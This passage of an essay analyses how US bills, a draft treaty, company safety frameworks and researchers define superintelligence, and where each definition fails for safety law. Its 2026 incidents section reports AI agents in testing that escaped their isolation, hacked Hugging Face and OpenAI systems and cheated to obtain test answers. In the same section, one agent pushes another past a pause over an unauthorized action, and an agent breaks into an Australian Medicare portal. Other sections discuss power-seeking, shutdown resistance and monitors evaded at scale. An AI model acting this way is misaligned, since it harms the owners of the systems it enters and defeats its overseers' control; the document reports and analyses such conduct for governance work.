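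This flaw matters less because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. Its main duties apply to anyone developing an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the system is superintelligent. Developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Anyone who refused, or who deployed such a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition of superintelligence only to assess whether the tested systems could reach it and to propose options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization.

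Economic change appears elsewhere in the bill as a kind of harm. The program would study incidents including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, the "and" would require all three to erode together, but the senators probably didn't mean that.

The bill also has a loophole like the "in orbit" one. It defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. The company would still have to take part in the program, a duty that applies even to companies that have only taken steps to start a training run.

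*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes the bill of the same name. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The analysis praises the bill's focus on catastrophic risks such as loss of control, and its requirement to disclose nearly everything about the most advanced systems before deployment. A broader AI bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office includes a testing program with the same name and similar duties.

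Congress has enacted a milder measure. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including technologies that might lead to AGI. A committee can study AGI without agreeing exactly where it begins, because no one breaks the law by developing it.

### "Match or exceed"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make it illegal to cross its threshold for superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

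The sponsors announced the bill on September 3, 2026, three weeks before introducing it, and their wording varied from the start. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range" of areas. The press release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence".

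Reports on the September 23 text all describe the higher bar, which requires a system to exceed human performance, not just match it. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) links to the text and describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press story *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (Fortune, 2026) and *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) both use "exceeds". These are paraphrases, and a journalist could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceeds", so only the statutory wording could settle a case.

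The table shows what each wording would ban. It leaves out the bill's other tests.

| System | "Match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the average adult at most tasks and is better at none | Banned, if "human" means an average adult | Allowed |
| Equals the median professional in every field | Banned, unless "human" means the best experts | Banned, if "human" means an average adult |
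| Far beyond the best experts in 30% of fields, poor in the rest | Banned, if 30% is "a broad range" | Allowed |
| Slightly better than the best experts in most fields | Banned | Banned |

The change from "a broad range" to "most" matters about as much as the change of verb. Neither wording specifies which humans the system is compared with, and this omission matters more than either change. A system with ordinary professional skill in every field exceeds the average adult in almost all of them, so a prosecutor could argue that even the stricter wording covers it.

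The ban's "match or exceed" wording would probably cover AGI. On the day the sponsors published their summary, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the summary had been law, he would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had broken it.

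The summary also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold, a phrase also used in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. This prevents a developer from exempting a superintelligence by adding a filter that anyone could remove. But connecting a model to more tools or running it on more chips is also easy, and could bring an ordinary model up to the threshold. A better version would limit which modifications count, for example to those a skilled team could make in a month for less than 1% of the cost of training.

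### Danger in place of economic change

The bill would also ban AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, and the September 23 version adds humanity's destruction. This clause applies on its own, so an AI that was superhuman only at cyberattacks or designing viruses might be illegal even if it were useless at everything else.

For a safety law, this is a more sensible test than economic growth, because an AI that could overthrow governments is dangerous whether or not it could also double farm output. But the test is just as hard to apply in advance. Nobody can run the experiment, and the answer depends on what resources the AI would have and how well people would resist. The phrase "capable of" in the combined definition raises a similar problem.

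*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes a related argument against proposals that define AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction. The law has to step in before the harm occurs, so it needs clear thresholds for earlier risky conditions. Rules on health and safety, product liability and export controls already work this way, and nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. If the definition is fuzzy, companies will satisfy its wording without becoming any safer.

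The Sanders and Casar bill does include precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. This ban covers a company's internal use, unlike the deployment ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Five of the six characteristics appear below, as Reason and Roll Call describe them, each with an example of a more ordinary system it might also cover.

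| Precursor characteristic | An ordinary system it might also cover |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A coding assistant that does part of an AI engineer's job |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A chemistry model for finding new drugs |
| Deceiving humans | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | A spam filter that retrains itself on new messages |
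| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | A program that security firms use to test their clients' defenses |

A court might decide that a poker program is legal because it could never "lead to" superintelligence. Stating in the text that such programs are legal would be safer.

Nuclear law has much crisper precursors. By international convention, uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235, which a laboratory can measure. The bill follows the lawyer's advice to regulate precursors but not the advice to make them crisp, since no instrument measures a "capacity to deceive humans".

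### Critics and supporters of the ban

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. In their press release introducing the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen writes that people could dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

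This criticism is largely right, although a court might require that a system automate "the process" of research, not just some research tasks. The sponsors could reply that they want to stop today's leading developers, and Sanders has called for an immediate pause. But the bill deals with advanced AI separately. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, and then let companies apply for a charter. If the precursor list already banned every leading model, few would be left to charter.

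The September 3 summary suggests a possible solution. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence alone. That could work for some capabilities, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to speed up AI research without making the model much worse at programming in general.

Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done, but this point is weaker. Laws against drunk driving and keeping explosives at home also ban conduct before it causes harm, and after a harm as large as human disempowerment, prosecution might be impossible. His complaint that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones is more serious. A prison sentence for recklessness is reasonable when people can find out what the law prohibits. The lawyer's proposal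 goes further and recommends strict liability, which requires no bad intent. With precursors this vague, strict liability could punish a developer for an ability that no test had revealed.

Fortune reported that the bill has support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Casar argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

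Neither bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when both will lapse. Casar has said he would like the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the new bill would need to.

### A treaty that limits computing

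MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the simplest definition, "AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". It is also the easiest to escape, because an AI falls outside it if humans are still as good at even one task. But the definition mainly describes what the treaty is trying to prevent. The treaty would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, by restricting the computing and research that might produce it.

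The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also track AI chips, so that inspectors would know about any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore run a small project in secret, but would have great difficulty completing a banned one.

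The next table applies the definitions to four imaginary systems. The column for the Sanders and Casar bill uses the September 23 text as reported, including the precursors. The last column uses only the treaty's definition, not its computing limits.

| System | Combined definition | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient, vastly superhuman researcher, with world growth stuck at 3% | No | Only if it could modify itself to escape control | Yes | Only if it beats humans at every cognitive task |
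| Specialized systems that together raise world growth to 30% | No | No | Only those with a precursor | No |
| Biology model that can help design a weapon and do little else | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI that works alone for months, matches professionals in every field and can rewrite its own code | No | Yes, if rewriting could plausibly get around control | Yes | No |

None of the three texts requires revolutionary change across the economy, and neither does the Statement on Superintelligence. The closest thing to a speed condition is the precursor about greatly accelerating AI research, which concerns the speed of progress in one field.

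### Acceleration thresholds in company rules

Anyone drafting Casar's skinny bill could start from the leading developers' safety frameworks, in which the companies have tried to quantify that kind of acceleration. The frameworks set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a company will need before crossing them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. At that speed, for example, the step from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

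Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set a lower number. Its higher threshold for AI research was the ability to cause two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, in a single year. Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it. The company estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year for the world's best model, so two years of progress would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* in one year, the acceleration factor is

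$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln 35}$$

For example, a 200-fold increase would give a factor of 1.5, which is below the threshold. A lower threshold applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The September 2025 version compared progress with "historical rates" and dropped the number. A separate threshold covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost.

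| Company and version | Acceleration threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5 times, for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 2 times, over a year | 2018–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Substantially", such as 2 times | 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" | Historical rates |

A threshold based on fixed dates doesn't rise as ordinary progress speeds up, unlike one based on the combined definition's comparison with "contemporary civilization". But companies often revise their policies, and Anthropic substantially rewrote its own in February 2026. A law or contract that borrows a threshold should copy the wording instead of referring to a company's current policy, because otherwise the company could change the threshold by revising the policy.

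The companies can't measure acceleration directly before training a model. In 2025, they relied mostly on tests of research skill. OpenAI had models reproduce published papers and solve programming problems from its own work. Google DeepMind used a set of research engineering tasks that human experts had also tried. Anthropic combined such tests with surveys of its staff on whether a model could replace a junior colleague. These methods suit thresholds about doing someone's job better than thresholds about doubling the speed of a whole field.

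METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard the final judgment can be. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This at first seems to match a threshold of 2 exactly.

But AI caused most of the acceleration, not all of it. If it caused 60% of the increase, it raised the rate from 1 to 1.6, and something else accounted for the rest. On the other hand, if progress was already faster in 2024–2025 than in earlier years, doubling it would more than double the 2018–2024 average. METR also measured performance on tasks instead of effective compute, and looked at one company instead of the world's best model. So the finding can't show whether AI had crossed Anthropic's 2025 threshold, though it was clearly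 close enough to warrant a careful check. The acceleration was well short of OpenAI's factor of 5.

A lower threshold gives more warning but causes more false alarms. At five times the 2024 rate, three months of sustained acceleration equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so OpenAI would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after making more than a year's worth of advances. The other route to "Critical", a superhuman research scientist, exists partly to catch this earlier. This timing matters because OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Sanders and Casar cited this promise and similar ones from Anthropic and Meta as reasons for their bill, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up.

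### Training compute

Both bills and the draft treaty rely on training compute to decide which projects to regulate. It is a poor measure of intelligence, but a developer can calculate it before starting. For the most common kind of language model, the number of operations is about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The MIRI treaty would ban it, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause it, and the Hawley–Blumenthal program would not cover it.

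Of Schuett's criteria, compute best meets the two that the combined definition meets worst, precision and ease of checking. Compute is easy to check because large training runs leave bills, contracts and electricity records. But it is a poor measure of what a system can do. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a useless model, while a small model trained on biological data might be dangerous.

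A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. Chips also get cheaper, so the threshold would cover more and more routine projects, as the export limits of the 1990s came to cover desktop computers.

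The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. If approval took two years, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability would have fallen about ninefold by then.

Developers can also get around a threshold on training computation. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's training run might stay below the threshold even though it depends on the large model. They can build a product from several models, each just under the limit. Or they can let a finished model think for longer, which adds computation when it answers but not during training. A careful rule would count all the computation behind a system, including any used to generate its training data, but even that total would not show how many copies its owner could run.

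Compute therefore works best as a first filter. Officials can use it to choose which systems to test, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal program, and base heavier restrictions on the test results. The treaty instead bases the ban itself on compute, even though this will stop some harmless projects, because countries that distrust each other can count chips much more easily than they can agree on an intelligence test.

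### Profit as a trigger

*The Windfall Clause* (2020) uses only the economic part of the combined definition. Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe, two of the three people who wrote the model definition, worked on it with Cullen O'Keefe and others. Under the clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for instance more than 1% of gross world product. That threshold is about $1 trillion a year, ten times the sum in Microsoft and OpenAI's old agreement.

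The obligation would grow in steps, like income tax. A clause might require a company to give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of the part between 1% and 10%. With world output at $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion, for a total of $209 billion.

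Applying the clause doesn't require testing for intelligence or deciding whether AI caused the profits. Unlike a safety rule's, its obligations can begin after the change has happened, because nobody has to share the money before it exists. Inflation and ordinary growth don't erode the threshold because it is tied to world output.

The clause is weak because it applies to each company separately. Ten firms that each earned 0.9% of world output would together earn far more than a single firm earning 2%, but would owe much less. A developer could split itself up to owe less, so the clause would have to treat businesses under common control as one. If the firms were independent competitors, they would owe very little, however much AI had changed the economy.

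## What the definition leaves out of safety and governance work

The Windfall Clause deals with only one of the problems that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn hoped policymakers would prepare for. They grouped these problems under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Their definition explains why several of them would be so severe, but it leaves out many other dangers, some of which AI is already causing.

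### Four policy concerns

Efficiency covers anything that could shrink the total benefits of AI, including a race between developers. Bostrom and colleagues worry that companies competing to be first would spend less on safety research, refuse to wait while engineers install controls, and avoid safety methods that need a lot of computing power. The speed condition makes racing more tempting because a short lead becomes more valuable. If an AI makes technology advance ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

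The main concern under allocation is how to share very large gains, and it arises from the definition's condition of rapid, revolutionary change. For governments to give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year while spending only 5% of world output, output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. Six doublings would take about 210 years at that pace, but only 16 years at 30% annual growth.

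Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that in such a rich world, whether a wealthy country gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10% of its output. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. The argument depends on enormous growth. Three years of growth at 30% would raise output only 2.2-fold, and 5% of that would pay each person about $1,200 a year, so governments would still have to argue about what percentage to give.

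Population concerns the creation of new minds. If some AI systems can suffer, developers could mistreat huge numbers of them without noticing, because software has no face and may have no way to show distress. Copying could also let AIs outvote humans. If each copy of an AI had a vote and the number of copies doubled every day, the copies of a single AI would outnumber a million human voters in 20 days. A democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict copying, or let people buy influence by paying for copies.

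These problems arise because AI is artificial and software is easy to copy, so they don't depend on superhuman ability. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that people could begin mistreating AI well before it reaches human level, since some animals are widely thought to have moral status and an AI with similar abilities might have it too.

The last heading, process, covers how people make decisions. Treaties often take years to negotiate and ratify. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, 50 years' worth of progress would happen during a five-year negotiation, and the treaty might be obsolete before anyone signed it. The paper therefore recommends either institutions that can decide very quickly or some way to slow AI down. This concern comes almost entirely from the speed condition.

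### No condition on goals or control

The definition covers what an AI can achieve, but not what it is trying to do, whether it acts without instructions, or whether people can stop it. Two systems with the same superhuman abilities would both be superintelligent under this definition, even if one answers questions and shuts down when told to and the other copies itself to other computers to avoid being shut down.

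Bostrom and his co-authors treat control as a separate problem and want developers to find ways to ensure that superintelligent AI behaves as intended. This separation makes sense for research, because a definition that required AI to be uncontrollable would make it impossible to ask how to control a superintelligence. But a safety rule triggered only by the definition would apply equally to a superintelligent AI that resisted shutdown and one that didn't, and would not cover a somewhat less capable AI that resisted shutdown.

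When Senator Sanders announced his bill, he described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", according to Axios. Including control in the definition has the opposite weakness, because it could leave out a superhuman AI that always obeyed its owner, even if the owner wanted to overthrow a government.

### Dangers outside the definition

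The simplest omission is narrow AI that helps people build weapons or attack computers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion may arrive before AGI, however people define AGI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, however, treats help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk of general-purpose AI that does not "attach to narrow AI systems". This seems doubtful for biology, where a specialized model might give dangerous help without having general abilities.

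General AI at about human level can also be dangerous. A system no better than a competent programmer might still copy itself, steal money to rent computers, and hide from its developer. Criminals could also use it to make ordinary hacking much cheaper. Such a system would not meet the definition's ability condition because it would not greatly exceed human ability.

Third, the definition leaves out deep change that happens slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose its influence even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI plots to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers.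 If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to protect people from the economic part of this change, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. People might also grow richer as they lost influence, which would make the loss harder to notice.

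A gradual fall in workers' share of output could easily fail the definition's speed condition. If the share fell from 60% by one percentage point a year, it would take 60 years to reach zero, and economic growth might stay normal throughout.

The scenario makes some strong assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better at half of all jobs, companies and governments would still need them. Slow change also gives voters decades to object. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make objecting difficult, since companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not. Their evidence is mostly historical analogy, so it is hard to say how likely the scenario is. The combined definition would exclude it even if it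 were very likely.

A government could also use AI to gain power over its citizens much faster than this. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they can help overthrow a ruler who treats them badly. Machines could replace them without being better at the job, if they were cheap, numerous and obedient. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss this possibility, along with the risk that one developer gains a decisive lead, but AI far below their threshold could concentrate power in these ways.

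Finally, the definition refers to technological and economic "advances", so it leaves out AI that can only destroy. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that a virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Machines that copied themselves and consumed the Earth's resources could similarly cause a catastrophe without inventing any medicines. An AI that could cure every disease but wiped out humanity instead would still meet the definition, because it was capable of the advances.

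### Incidents in 2026

Some of these dangers have already appeared in mild forms. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online, turned an internal service into a message board, and broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

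The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. So they continued the attack for days, even though it could not improve their scores.

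Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

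The main model involved was roughly as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. It was clearly good at hacking, since the agents found several flaws that nobody had known about. But the agents got in one another's way, and nothing suggests that the model could have transformed medicine or transportation. Much of the agents' strength came from their number, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated the danger. Over a thousand took part, and OpenAI thinks that sharing discoveries let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone.

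OpenAI's explanation mostly concerns goals and control, which the definition leaves out. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. At least one agent recognized that an action was unauthorized and paused, but another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

The breach of an Australian government website in June involved a much more ordinary task. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was doing health research when it entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the incident, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials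 as furious. Institutions failed to keep up with AI in this case, even though no technological revolution was under way.

None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe, and people stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The incidents are strong evidence that AI can escape control long before it meets the combined definition, but much weaker evidence that such AI could cause outcomes as bad as human extinction.

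Lawmakers have proposed controls on AI without waiting for superintelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the bill cites the incident as an example and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

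### Definitions built around danger

Some researchers define advanced AI by the features that would make it dangerous. Andrew Critch and David Krueger use the term "prepotent AI". An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would have two results:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

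The first part of Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI is close to transformative AI, and the second adds loss of control. They describe three abilities that might each make an AI prepotent: doing science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together, copying itself too quickly for people to respond, and persuading nations to give up their resources. Only the first ability resembles superintelligence. They deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence because an AI could threaten human survival without having every ability in Bostrom's definition.

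"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" argues that most prepotent AI would be deadly unless its developers took great care. People need oxygen, liquid water, food, and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on Mars or under the ocean. A large, unstoppable change to the Earth could therefore kill everyone as a side effect.

The definition covers self-copying machines that invent nothing, which the combined definition misses, and it has no speed condition. But it leaves out a superintelligence that people can switch off, which the combined definition includes. It might also leave out much of a gradual loss of influence, because for a long time humanity could still reverse the change if it united, even though in that scenario it doesn't.

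The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith looks for features that would lead an AI to seek power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
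- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what it could gain from having more power over people and its surroundings.

The Go program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A system that writes excellent business plans but doesn't use them to pursue an objective lacks agentic planning. An AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness could see that getting more money, getting more computers or avoiding shutdown would help it achieve almost any objective. Carlsmith worries that if its objectives were wrong, it would work against people who tried to correct it.

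APS covers an AI that excels at hacking and strategy but can't do chemistry, which the combined definition would exclude. APS also doesn't require any particular rate of economic growth, because Carlsmith regards human disempowerment as a possible result of such AI and doesn't want to build the result into the definition. However, APS would exclude an AI that might revolutionize technology by answering scientists' questions without pursuing any objective of its own, which the combined definition would include.

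Carlsmith admits that some APS systems might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold of ability could cover every dangerous system and no harmless ones.

The survey of 20 jurisdictions sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It includes systems that people can't reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, systems that resist or get around human oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves. The table compares all four definitions.

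| Case | Combined definition | Prepotent AI | APS | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient superintelligence that people can switch off | Yes | No | Only if it plans towards objectives | Only if it recursively improves itself |
| Mindless machines that copy themselves too fast for anyone to stop | No | Yes, if they transform the Earth | No | Yes |
| Superhuman hacker and strategist, mediocre at everything else | No | Only if its effects are vast and unstoppable | Yes, if it plans and understands power | Only if it evades oversight |
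| The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face | No | No, people stopped them | Undecided, since they may not have outperformed the best hackers | Yes, they got around oversight |
| Narrow biology model that helps a terrorist | No | No | No | No |
| Obedient AI that slowly replaces people in every institution | Not if change stays slow | Not while people could still reverse it | Not necessarily | No |

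None of the four covers the biology model, so a safety rule needs a separate test for help with weapons. The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because the danger comes from how society uses many AI systems and might not be visible in any one of them.

### The case for a high bar

Supporters of the combined definition could reply that its omissions are deliberate. Bostrom and his co-authors chose a radical scenario because they expected its political problems to differ from those of near-term AI. One example is their "super-persuader", which could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Law and ethics rely heavily on consent, which would mean little in a deal with such a system. A committee working on current problems such as data breaches will probably never discuss this.

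*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives another reason to study the extreme case. It argues that an AI with authority over people could not meet several requirements of good governance if its abilities were radically greater than theirs. Voters can often tell when a human minister has made a mistake, but they might have no way to judge an AI's decisions if they couldn't understand them. The problem would be much smaller with a human-level AI.

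This is a good reason to research superintelligence, but a poor reason to wait for it before acting. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that a law might take to pass. Bostrom and his co-authors themselves want any drastic measures to come in time to prevent a catastrophe, so someone has to prepare them in advance.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people use it. It suggests that labor and education policies can wait for changes in the economy, which governments have more time to observe. In war games held in 2024, players' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

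Acting early also gives people practice, though some lessons may not carry over to more powerful systems. Critch and Krueger warn that safety methods that work only on today's AI could make people overconfident. For instance, a monitor that can follow a thousand agents might miss what a million are doing. Developers should therefore start with the systems they have and keep asking whether each safeguard would still work on a much more capable one.

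### Choosing a definition

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose wording is a bad proxy for what lawmakers care about. Maas advises starting from the task, which makes such misspecification less likely.

| Task | Suitable definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring how politics and ethics might change in the extreme case | The combined definition | Leaves out most of what happens earlier |
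| Deciding when a developer needs stronger safeguards | Tests for loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons | Tests can miss abilities, especially those of large groups of agents |
| Studying whether AI might seek power | APS | Planning and awareness come in degrees |
| Studying how AI could cause human extinction | Prepotent AI | Nobody can safely test whether an AI is unstoppable |
| Protecting people's influence over society | Trends such as workers' share of output and the share of major decisions made by AI | No agreed level at which to act |
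| Forecasting growth or planning for unemployment | The change and speed conditions alone | Economic evidence arrives late |
| Sharing very large profits | A profit threshold, as in the Windfall Clause | Misses gains spread over many companies |
| Protecting digital minds | Evidence that an AI can suffer or has other interests, whatever its abilities | No reliable test |

One system can meet some of these definitions and not others. The agents that breached Hugging Face needed stronger safeguards immediately, but they were no reason to plan for mass unemployment. A government that has several of these tasks should use several definitions, each with its own name. If it called them all "superintelligence", a company whose AI didn't meet the strictest definition could claim that none of the rules applied.
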